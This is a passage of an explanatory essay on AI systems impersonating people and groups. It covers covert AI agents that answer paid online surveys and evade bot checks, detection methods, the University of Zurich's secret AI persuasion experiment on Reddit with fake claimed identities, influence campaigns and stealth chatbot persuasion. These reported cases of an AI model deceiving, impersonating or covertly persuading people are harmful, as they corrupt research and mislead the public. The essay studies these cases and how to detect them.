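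The objection is stronger for groups that others have often spoken for. Wang and colleagues give the example of autistic people, many of whom want less stigma and better accommodation, while relatives and carers who speak on their behalf may press for medical treatment. They also mention studies in which sighted people wore blindfolds to stand in for blind people. Part of the harm in such cases comes from substitutes getting things wrong, which perfect fidelity would prevent. But people who take part in research can reject a question, raise a problem nobody asked about or withdraw. If a simulation takes their place, they lose that influence, and the researcher alone decides what is discussed.

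How much this matters depends on what the simulation replaces. Using it to check the wording of a form before blind people fill it in takes nothing away from them, but designing a public service from simulated testimony about blindness does take something away, even if every sentence is one that a blind person might have written. Replacing a multiple-choice poll takes less away from a group than replacing interviews or a consultation, because ordinary surveys already give participants little control over the questions.

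Wang and colleagues accept that researchers may also prefer a model when a study would expose participants to distressing content. Hullman and colleagues mention proposals to simulate riskier versions of studies such as the Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. But if a study is too dangerous to run on people, nobody can check whether the simulation is right. Labelling abusive messages is a better use, because a few willing and well-supported people can label a sample, and researchers can compare the model's labels with theirs before leaving the rest to the model.

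## AI agents that answer surveys as people

Researchers who knowingly use simulated respondents can check their answers against those of real people, but when researchers don't know that an AI answered a survey, they count its answers as human. Many researchers find participants through online platforms such as Prolific, CloudResearch and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which pay people small sums to take surveys. An AI agent that passes as a participant can collect the payment, and its answers stay in the data.

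### One plausible person at a time

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a survey-answering agent from OpenAI's o4-mini model. He ran each experiment with 300 personas, drawing their age, gender, race, education, income, state and party at random, with probabilities based on US census estimates. He wanted each completed survey to look plausible to a reasonable researcher, but did not aim to match the distribution of answers in the population.

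The answers were largely consistent with one another and with each persona's background. Average monthly rent rose from $591 for personas in the lowest income bracket to $2,154 in the highest, and those who paid more rent reported more bathrooms. One 88-year-old persona had three children but spent no time at children's sports events, because hers had grown up. Personas who had not finished high school named 30% of US state capitals correctly, compared with 95.5% for postgraduates. The agent also passed nearly all the standard checks for bots and careless participants.

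As a group, the personas were less convincing. None of those under 30 owned a home, while 94.3% of those over 65 did. Any one 27-year-old may well rent, but even if only 10% of Americans under 30 owned homes, the chance that a random sample of 50 would include no homeowners is about 0.5%. When asked to name America's main military rival, 86.3% of the personas chose China and the rest chose Russia. These patterns look like the within-group flattening found in openly simulated respondents.

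### From one survey to a whole panel

Westwood acknowledges that he had no human comparison group. Gordon argues in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that the agent therefore looks human only by Westwood's own definition. The personas correctly named 74.8% of state capitals overall, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for ordinary people. Their knowledge rose with education, as it should, but started too high.

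Another objection is that completing one survey is much easier than lasting in a managed panel, where a company verifies its participants and tracks them over time. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that an agent would need an established account and would have to avoid suspicion across many surveys. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, likens this to the difference between taking money from a piggy bank and from a bank vault. Westwood did not test whether an agent could last in a managed panel. To save time, he generated the answers for his main results without entering them into a survey site, and documented the full process only as an example.

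Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld his code, so others cannot verify his claims. This is only partly fair, because he published the code that generates and analyses the answers and withheld the scripts that submit them, to prevent misuse. Other researchers can therefore check whether the answers are coherent, but they cannot use his agent to test a platform's defences.

Several of the critics have ties to survey companies. Gordon, who also co-wrote the reply, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise it. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published Westwood's paper, awarded it the Cozzarelli Prize in April 2026, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). The journal rejected the reply a month later. The critics' ties are a reason to examine their evidence carefully, but the missing human comparison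 and panel test are real gaps in Westwood's paper.

### How often agents turn up

Gordon, Rothschild and others then looked for agents in real samples. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. The researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses in 12 of the samples, but around 16% of the 400 in the thirteenth, which came from MTurk. Even the MTurk responses may not have come from AI agents. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that took the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. Gordon suspects the responses came from older bots that follow a simple script.

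Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. In a trial, the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and all 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot verify the findings because Prolific has not made the tool available.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, university researchers Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on 211 people in person and on a range of AI agents. They kept and published the five tests that people rarely failed and agents often did. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. Among respondents on seven platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, which was not significantly above the in-person rate, to 41% on MTurk. People can also fail by pasting in text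 from elsewhere, so these figures do not measure agents alone.

Agents that worked alone with an extended version of Westwood's instructions were detected every time. The most effective test examined how respondents entered their answers, so an agent could give a plausible answer and still be caught. One agent escaped detection, but its designer knew all the tests and could practise on them. Each survey took it 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, for a payment of $1. Westwood had estimated about five cents per survey for his own agent.

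Unusual data alone is weak evidence of AI agents. In early 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested, based partly on response times, that one of their Prolific datasets might already contain responses from bots. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* compared the data with results from a similar offline task and concluded that the concern was unfounded. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the original team conceded that its evidence was insufficient, but showed on video that bots can complete three typical kinds of online experiment.

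Surveys that anyone can join through a public link have fewer defences than managed panels. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a 2025 survey whose organisers expected about 60 responses. They received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected AI had generated most of the responses.

### People who use AI for help

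Asking a chatbot for help with a survey is different from using an AI agent to answer it, and the person asking may be honest about who they are. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of help directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, then looked for conversations where ChatGPT supplied part of an answer while the person was taking a study.

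They found such help in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions (1%) and detected no increase between December 2022 and February 2026. Twenty-one people, about 5% of the group, made 64% of the assisted submissions. In 40% of these submissions, the person consulted ChatGPT only once.

Other estimates are much higher, partly because they count different things. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* is based on participants' reports of their own AI use. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* uses keystrokes from 928 people to check whether they could have typed their answers themselves.

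| What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% | Sehgal and colleagues |
| Weekly ChatGPT users with at least one such submission | 68% | Sehgal and colleagues |
| Prolific workers who say they have ever used AI on a study | 11% | Sehgal and colleagues |
| Participants who say they have used AI on open-ended questions | 34% | *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* |
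| Prolific participants whose answers seem to come from AI or another outside source | about 9% | *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* |
| AI-assisted responses in a series of small surveys | under 10% on Prolific, over 80% on MTurk | *A Penny for Your Prompts* |

The first two rows describe the same people. Most had used ChatGPT on a study at some point, but they rarely did so. Participants also use AI more in studies that ask for a lot of writing than in the average study.

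In a 2026 letter, Westwood and Frederick gave a higher estimate of AI use than Sehgal and colleagues, after auditing one platform for unusual typing speed and pasting. Sehgal and colleagues cite the letter's projection that a 4.4% rate of AI assistance would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. Rothschild and colleagues think the audit overstates what a typical researcher would see, because they found no sign that it used established methods to detect and discourage AI use. They also criticise the letter for omitting the questionnaire and not explaining how the participants were chosen.

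The 1% figure could be too low, because about three-quarters of the 408 people also used another chatbot more than once a month and the researchers could not see those conversations. It could also be too high, because weekly ChatGPT users probably get more help from ChatGPT than other Prolific workers do. The figure covers only Prolific, which is one of the better platforms.

Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of submissions made with AI help and 99.7% of the others. They paid for all 60 of the assisted submissions to studies whose instructions explicitly prohibited AI. About half of the assisted submissions used AI for ratings, multiple-choice questions or other fixed-format answers, which Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers does not check.

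### How covert answers bias results about a subgroup

Even a small number of agents can distort the results for a small group. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people includes 80 real members of a group and 20 agents that claim to belong to it. The agents are 2% of the sample but 20% of the group. If the real members split 50–30–20 between support, opposition and "unsure", and the agents split 90–10–0, the researcher will report 58–26–16. The error in any percentage or average is

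ε(a − h),

where ε is the agents' share of the group, a is their result and h is the real members' result. Recruiting more people does not reduce the error if the agents' share stays the same.

Agents could well be concentrated in samples of small groups, because a study of a rare group pays only those who say they belong to it. People already lie to get into studies. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Litman's team showed pictures of everyday objects to MTurk respondents with a history of poor-quality data. Of these respondents, 96% used Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant, which suggested that they were people in India and not bots. A model that answers as an American is unlikely to use such names. The respondents also favoured "yes" over "no", which can help someone pass a study's screening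 questions.

Although agents' answers vary too little, the group's overall spread may look almost normal. If real members' answers have a mean of μₕ and a standard deviation of σₕ, and the agents' have μₐ and σₐ, the variance of the mixture is

(1 − ε)σₕ² + εσₐ² + ε(1 − ε)(μₕ − μₐ)².

Suppose real members' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 30, agents' ratings have one of 15, and the two averages are 20 points apart. If agents make up 20% of the group, they move its average by 4 points but lower its standard deviation only from 30 to 28.8. The gap between the two averages adds back much of the variation that the agents' more uniform answers remove. A researcher who checked only the spread would probably not notice the agents.

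Covert AI answers can also distort experiments. Westwood used the agent's personas to repeat a study in which people are more willing to support a US military strike on a non-democracy than on a democracy. In an earlier human replication, 50% supported a strike on the non-democracy and 41% supported one on the democracy. Among the agent's personas, the figures were 57% and 23%. If one participant in ten were such an agent, the measured effect would rise from 9 points to 11.5. Westwood attributes the exaggeration to the model inferring the researcher's hypothesis, which it usually identified correctly when asked. Its training data may also have included descriptions of the study.

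The bias can also make effects look smaller. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* estimates from simulations that the outsourced answers it found could shrink an effect by 10% and raise the number of participants needed by up to 30%.

To look for bias in real survey data, Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people surveyed in person. After they removed everyone who had failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person average. But people who use AI on surveys presumably do find it more acceptable, so some of the removed ratings may have been sincere.

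Someone who wants to change a poll's result may need very few false answers. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 people. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 one-sided answers would have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. This assumes that the agents are already in the sample. He considers polls that recruit people by postal address or random phone number likely to be immune.

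Chatbots can make a group's survey answers more alike even when every respondent really belongs to the group. Gaskell's *AI in Surveys* reports on a study in which 34% of participants said they had used AI. Men, Black participants and Republicans were among those slightly more likely to use it for help with writing. AI-written text was more neutral and abstract than human answers from before ChatGPT's release, especially on subjects such as race and politics. If Black participants use AI more than white participants do, their written answers could look blander and more alike for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

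### Similar answers as a clue

Comparing many of an agent's answers can reveal that it is an AI even when no single answer would. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had AI agents imitate individual respondents to three surveys from before 2020, when the real answers could not have come from a chatbot. Existing detectors, which assess one text at a time, did little better than chance. Across a whole survey, however, the agents were more regular than people. In a survey of PhD students, the length of an agent's answers typically varied half as much as a person's. In a survey about mental health, agents typically filled in ten text fields, while people filled in two.

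The researchers combined four such clues into one suspicion score. A randomly chosen agent scored higher than a randomly chosen person 75% of the time, compared with 61% for the best existing detector in each test and 50% for guessing. The method needs several open-ended questions per survey and worked less well when the agents were told to avoid the habits that produce these clues.

The score is not accurate enough to decide whom to exclude. When set to wrongly flag 5% of people, it catches 27.7% of agents. If 10 of 1,000 respondents are agents, it will flag about 3 of them, along with about 50 people. Wrongly excluding people can also bias the results for a subgroup. Westwood warns that harder tests for detecting AI may screen out people with less education and non-native English speakers.

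*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which one answer contained the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Few answers are that easy to spot, but researchers can also compare respondents with each other. An earlier version of the paper, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), describes identical answers from different participants, which exposed responses that had passed other checks. WULab's guide for researchers, *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, also treats near-identical phrasing as a warning sign.

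Several honest people may submit near-identical answers because they asked the same chatbot to improve their wording, so the similarity does not show who submitted them. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the most common reason participants gave for using AI was that they needed help expressing their thoughts. A researcher also has nothing to compare when an agent takes many surveys but appears only once in each. The platform can see every survey an account has taken, so Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms combine warning signs across studies to find the few people responsible for most AI-assisted submissions.

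## Claimed identities in online debate and influence campaigns

People who send AI agents into surveys usually claim an identity to get paid, while people who claim one in a public debate want to be believed. Readers may defer to someone who says they have firsthand experience of the issue, and they often see only one or two of that person's comments.

### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, even partly, they award its writer a "delta".

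404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700 AI comments. One account, writing "as a Black man", said Black Lives Matter had been spread by algorithms and by media companies that Black people do not own. Another claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) list other claimed identities, including a trauma counsellor and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

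*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft, reports the results of an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply, all written by language models such as GPT-4o. A researcher read every reply before it went online.

| Kind of reply | What the model had to work with | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
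| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, plus further training on replies that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human replies, for comparison | | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The personalised replies earned deltas at a higher rate than about 99% of the people who had posted at least 30 comments on the forum in the previous year.

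The comparison probably overstates the models' advantage. The human figure covers everybody's direct replies, including hasty ones. The researchers also analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they had replied to, because the rest had since been deleted. If people who kept their opinion were more likely to delete their post, leaving those posts out would raise the models' success rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%. The comment total may include follow-ups in the same discussion, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but 8% is still almost three times the human rate.

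The draft also reports that users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments, but this is weak evidence that nobody suspected it. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that users could discuss the fake accounts there without breaking one of the forum's rules, so anyone with suspicions may have kept quiet. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, count 34 accounts. Reddit had already removed 21 of them for violating its terms of service, though it is unclear whether it had recognised them as AI.

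### The complaint and its outcome

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify this and that disclosure would have made the study impossible.

The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university and informed the forum's users on 26 April. They objected that nobody had consented and that a model had searched people's posting histories for personal traits. According to the CMV Mod Team, the researchers had also switched from the "values based arguments" the ethics committee had approved to personalised ones, without asking the committee again. The moderators wanted the university to apologise, review how it had approved the study, advise against publication and require researchers to get moderators' permission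 in future. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness without deceiving anyone, by using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. But it said it had no power to stop publication, that the risks were minimal and that the project yielded important insights. Other researchers disagreed. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that users would stop trusting that they were talking to people, and that the forum could not work without that trust.

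Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the remaining accounts and announced formal legal demands. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers decided not to publish. A university spokesperson said the ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. The spokesperson added that this advice was not binding.

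### Why the experiment does not isolate claimed identity

The experiment cannot show that the claimed identities made the arguments more persuasive, because the researchers varied what the models knew about the reader and how one model was trained, but not who the writer claimed to be. To test the effect of a claimed identity, they would have had to choose at random whether to include a phrase such as "as a Black man" in an otherwise identical argument.

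The personalised replies were tailored to the reader's likely identity. The model could do this without claiming an identity of its own, so these replies don't test the effect of claiming one. They did only about one percentage point better than generic replies, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of 1,532 of the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify them. The writer claimed an identity in 42.9% of the comments. These identities included occupations and experiences, such as being a lawyer or an immigrant, so the writer may have claimed a race or religion in far fewer comments. The archive does not record which kind of reply each comment was.

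Comparing the deltas of comments that claim an identity with those of comments that don't would not show whether the claim had an effect, either. The models may have claimed to be survivors mainly in discussions of sexual violence, for example. People in those discussions might concede points more readily, which would earn the comments more deltas even if the claim did nothing, or they might hold firmer opinions, which could hide the effect of a claim that did help.

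### Influence campaigns with borrowed identities

Influence campaigns have also used models to pose as members of groups. In May 2024, OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to five covert operations, one of them run by Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. NPR's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* describes Stoic's fake accounts, which posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens. The accounts praised Israel's military and criticised the UN agency for Palestinian refugees and antisemitism at universities. Stoic used AI to write comments and articles and to invent biographies for the accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

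A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) described a campaign of Chinese origin that invented US veterans critical of the government. One Bluesky account used an AI-generated "Veterans for Justice" logo as its profile picture. The campaign posted comments both for and against tariffs, which suggests it was trying to deepen divisions rather than win an argument.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) reported on two further groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Operators in one group posed as Americans of various backgrounds and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. They also posed as Chinese immigrants, workers, students and mothers living in the United States, and encouraged a former Chinese police officer there to criticise the country. OpenAI has a stake in this debate, since it depends on data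 centres and the second group was connected to accounts that spread false claims about the company.

Another network was active during the campaign for the November 2026 US midterms, although most of its videos were about Canada. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) traced 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that took videos of real influencers, replaced their voices with AI ones and redrew their lips to match new scripts. These accounts used the faces of particular people rather than inventing members of a group. The same man appeared in one video predicting Canada's economic collapse and in another describing a bright future for the country without the United States.

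The table compares how far the four campaigns spread.

| Campaign | Claimed identities | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Stoic, 2024 | Jewish students, African Americans, concerned citizens | No significant audience |
| "Uncle Spam", 2025 | US veterans | Several platforms, with few or no likes or reposts for most posts on X |
| Data centre campaign, 2026 | Americans of various backgrounds, Chinese immigrants | Little or no observable engagement for most posts |
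| Stolen faces, 2026 | Real influencers | 22.1 million plays of 3,201 videos in three months |

The fake accounts posing as group members reached almost nobody. Ben Nimmo, who led OpenAI's investigations, told NPR that AI helps such campaigns produce more text but does not solve the problem of getting it to people in a credible way. Some of the few real users who responded to the 2024 campaigns did so only to call them fake.

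The videos reached far more people, perhaps because platforms recommend short videos to people who do not follow the account, or because the faces were real. Nearly a quarter of the plays came from one invented story about an ultimatum from President Trump. Plays do not measure persuasion, and one person can account for several.

### Known campaigns are a biased sample

Most of these campaigns are known only because a company or research group detected them, so the known cases may understate how often campaigns reach a large audience. Suppose 20 of 100 campaigns reach a large audience and 80 don't. If clumsy campaigns are easier to spot, investigators might catch 40 of the 80 unsuccessful ones but only 2 of the 20 successful ones. About 5% of the known campaigns (2 of 42) would then have reached a large audience, compared with 20% of all campaigns.

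The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since a campaign with millions of viewers attracts more scrutiny than one nobody sees. But developers can only detect misuse of their own models. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese models that operators run on their own computers, where no developer can monitor their use. The company found it ironic that the two groups it caught had used American AI.

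The Zurich experiment shows how a campaign can stay off such a list. Reddit removed some of the accounts, but the public learned that they were part of a coordinated operation only because the researchers told the moderators, which people running a malicious campaign would not have done.

### Does deception need less fidelity than research?

The Zurich account that claimed to be a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter only had to sound like one such person, and such people exist. It makes no difference to a deceiver whether the models would have given that opinion to 2% or 90% of simulated Black men, though it does matter to a researcher.

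A deceiver can also throw away unconvincing texts. If a share p of a model's texts is believable, the chance that at least one of n drafts is believable is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

provided the drafts are independent. With only one text in five believable, ten drafts would contain at least one good one 89% of the time. A researcher cannot select answers in this way, because discarding the unconvincing ones changes the percentages. But the calculation is optimistic. A model that flattens a group tends to repeat the same mistake in every draft, and someone outside the group may not recognise which draft its members would believe.

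Individual texts can be convincing. Readers could not tell GPT-3's short lists of words about political parties from lists written by people. Westwood's agent passed nearly all the standard checks for careless participants and bots, and Black raters often found model-written passages in their dialect plausible.

The Zurich results also give some reason to doubt that closer imitation always helps. One model was trained on the forum's successful replies to match the community's style and unwritten norms, but its replies earned deltas only about half as often as the generic ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the generic replies came from several models and the community-aligned ones from a single specially trained model.

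A stereotyped persona is more likely to fool outsiders than members of the group it imitates, but a persona that appeals to shared experience has to convince those members, who are best able to spot a mistake. The fake Americans who complained about electricity bills addressed other Americans, and the fake Chinese immigrants addressed a Chinese immigrant.

The risk of exposure also grows with the number of posts. If each post has a 1% chance of being exposed, independently of the others, 100 posts have a 37% chance of all escaping exposure, and 500 posts have less than a 1% chance. In practice, exposures are not independent, because someone who spots one fake may look for others like it. Steel found the network of stolen faces by following the same formats, titles, captions and typing errors from account to account.

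The Zurich comments shared patterns that no single comment would reveal. Jaidka and Ahmed found that nearly all made some claim to authority. About 75% cited outside sources and 65% drew on supposed personal experience, whereas earlier studies found no claim to authority in most human counter-arguments on the forum. About 93% of the AI comments also disagreed with or corrected the other person, but this is weaker evidence of a difference from human replies because the forum requires direct replies to challenge the original post. A fairer comparison would use human replies from the same discussions, and Jaidka and Ahmed leave that for future work.

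Deceiving a stranger once therefore requires a less faithful impersonation than research does. A campaign that posts hundreds of comments, or addresses members of the group it imitates, needs more variety and accuracy, but it still does not need to match the group's actual split of opinion. A thousand fake veterans could all oppose a tariff that most real veterans support, as long as their reasons and wording differed enough.

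### Does a claimed identity make AI text more persuasive?

A believable identity is of limited use if it does not change anyone's mind. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether it does. In the experiment, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discussed a political issue with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's party and, separately, whether it agreed with the participant. The Zurich experiment lacked this kind of variation.

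Participants' views of the parties changed, but neither the chatbot's party nor its stance measurably changed participants' own positions. At the start, participants felt 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. The table shows how the other three kinds of chatbot changed that gap, compared with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed with them.

| Chatbot's party and stance | Change in the warmth gap | Main reason |
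|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 points | Warmer feelings towards the other party |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 points | Cooler feelings towards their own party |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 points | Warmer feelings towards the other party |

The effect of a disagreeing chatbot from the other party disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly identified its stance. Talking with an agreeing chatbot from the other party also made that party's position on the issue seem 11.3 points closer to the participant's own. A disagreeing chatbot from the participant's own party reduced that distance by only 2.2 points.

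Nearly all the differences between the groups had disappeared when 1,627 of the participants took another survey at least four weeks later.

These results suggest that fake identities may mislead readers about a group's views even without the persuasion people usually fear. A fake Republican who supports a Democratic policy may win no converts to it but still make Democrats think that Republicans are closer to them than they are. By the same logic, a fake Black opponent of Black Lives Matter might change what readers believe Black people think. The experiment does not show this directly, because it tested only party identity and participants knew they were talking to an AI. Participants also chose an issue that mattered to them, so their opinions may have been hard to change.

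Other evidence suggests that shared identity has a small effect on persuasion. In the master's thesis *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) had a chatbot use in-group or out-group messages. Both changed attitudes, and neither worked better.

A larger body of work tests whether tailoring a message to the reader, as the personalised replies in Zurich did, makes it more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages on controversial political issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared appeals for donations and found that personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of its two studies. Falsely personalised appeals, which got the reader's identity wrong, did worse than both other kinds in each study.

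Readers do respond to a model's perceived political bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. The model was less persuasive when a short message had warned participants that it was biased against their party. An influence campaign might therefore gain more from hiding a hostile source than from claiming a sympathetic one. A Chinese operator who poses as an American veteran does both, and none of these experiments separates the two effects.

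### Covert persuasion in everyday use

A covert message also has to reach people, as the unsuccessful campaigns show. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much reach matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and gave 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

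The secret arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations on average. Another group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the effect of the secret arguments corresponds to about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the effect of the open conversation to about 21 points.

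Part of the reason is that many participants never saw the message. After five weeks, only a third of those with the secretly persuasive chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% had still seen no mention by the end. The average effect of a message is roughly the share of people it reaches multiplied by its effect on each of them. The secret instructions raised the share who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those people.

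That is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so limited reach is not the whole explanation. A passing mention in a conversation about something else may not be very persuasive. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants whose conversations offered more openings for the subject saw more arguments but did not change their minds more.

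Participants who used the secretly persuasive chatbot were also slightly more likely to rate it as biased and as trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The chatbot never pretended to be a person, so the experiment tests the effect of a hidden aim, not a claimed identity. The chatbot also had to wait for users to raise a suitable subject, whereas people on a debating forum ask for counter-arguments. In an earlier test from the same project, which came closer to those forum conditions, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either balanced or instructed to present social media more favourably. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. Covert influence seems to work better when people are already discussing the subject, which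 may partly explain why the Zurich accounts did so well.

Velez and colleagues point out that even an effect this small could matter in a close election, and that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use chatbots more. But they chose a subject on which opinions should be fairly easy to change, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive subjects.

### Countermeasures

Developers prohibit much of this use. Jaidka and Ahmed note that the January 2025 version of OpenAI's usage policies restricts disinformation and false online engagement, and requires disclosure when people are interacting with an automated system. OpenAI enforces its rules by banning accounts, and its models sometimes refuse requests, as they did in the data centre campaign when asked to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. Neither measure affects an operator who runs a downloaded model.

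Platforms can remove accounts regardless of which model the accounts use. A moderator of r/ChangeMyView told Retraction Watch that the Zurich accounts had broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation by claiming to be Black or a survivor of sexual assault. *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Mimic Black Women* (Hill, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the two platforms began to act against AI-generated influencers that appeared to use Black women's content without consent. Automatic labelling is less dependable. TikTok's system labelled only 4% of the stolen-face videos built on real creators' footage as AI-generated, and all 293 accounts were still active on 11 November.

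Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that an AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. It is debatable whether this last duty covers forum comments. The Act, adopted in 2024, set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply with the marking requirement.

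Article 5 of the same law prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make informed decisions. It could apply to the worst cases even where the duty to disclose does not. But a foreign campaign that already hides its origin is unlikely to obey either article, so enforcement depends on someone detecting the campaign.

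Disclosure also addresses only part of the problem. Readers of a labeled comment would know that no Black man or veteran wrote it, which matters if they would otherwise treat it as testimony. But the label might not make the argument less persuasive. Participants in the basic income experiment knew they were talking to a chatbot, and a single conversation still moved their opinions by 21 points.
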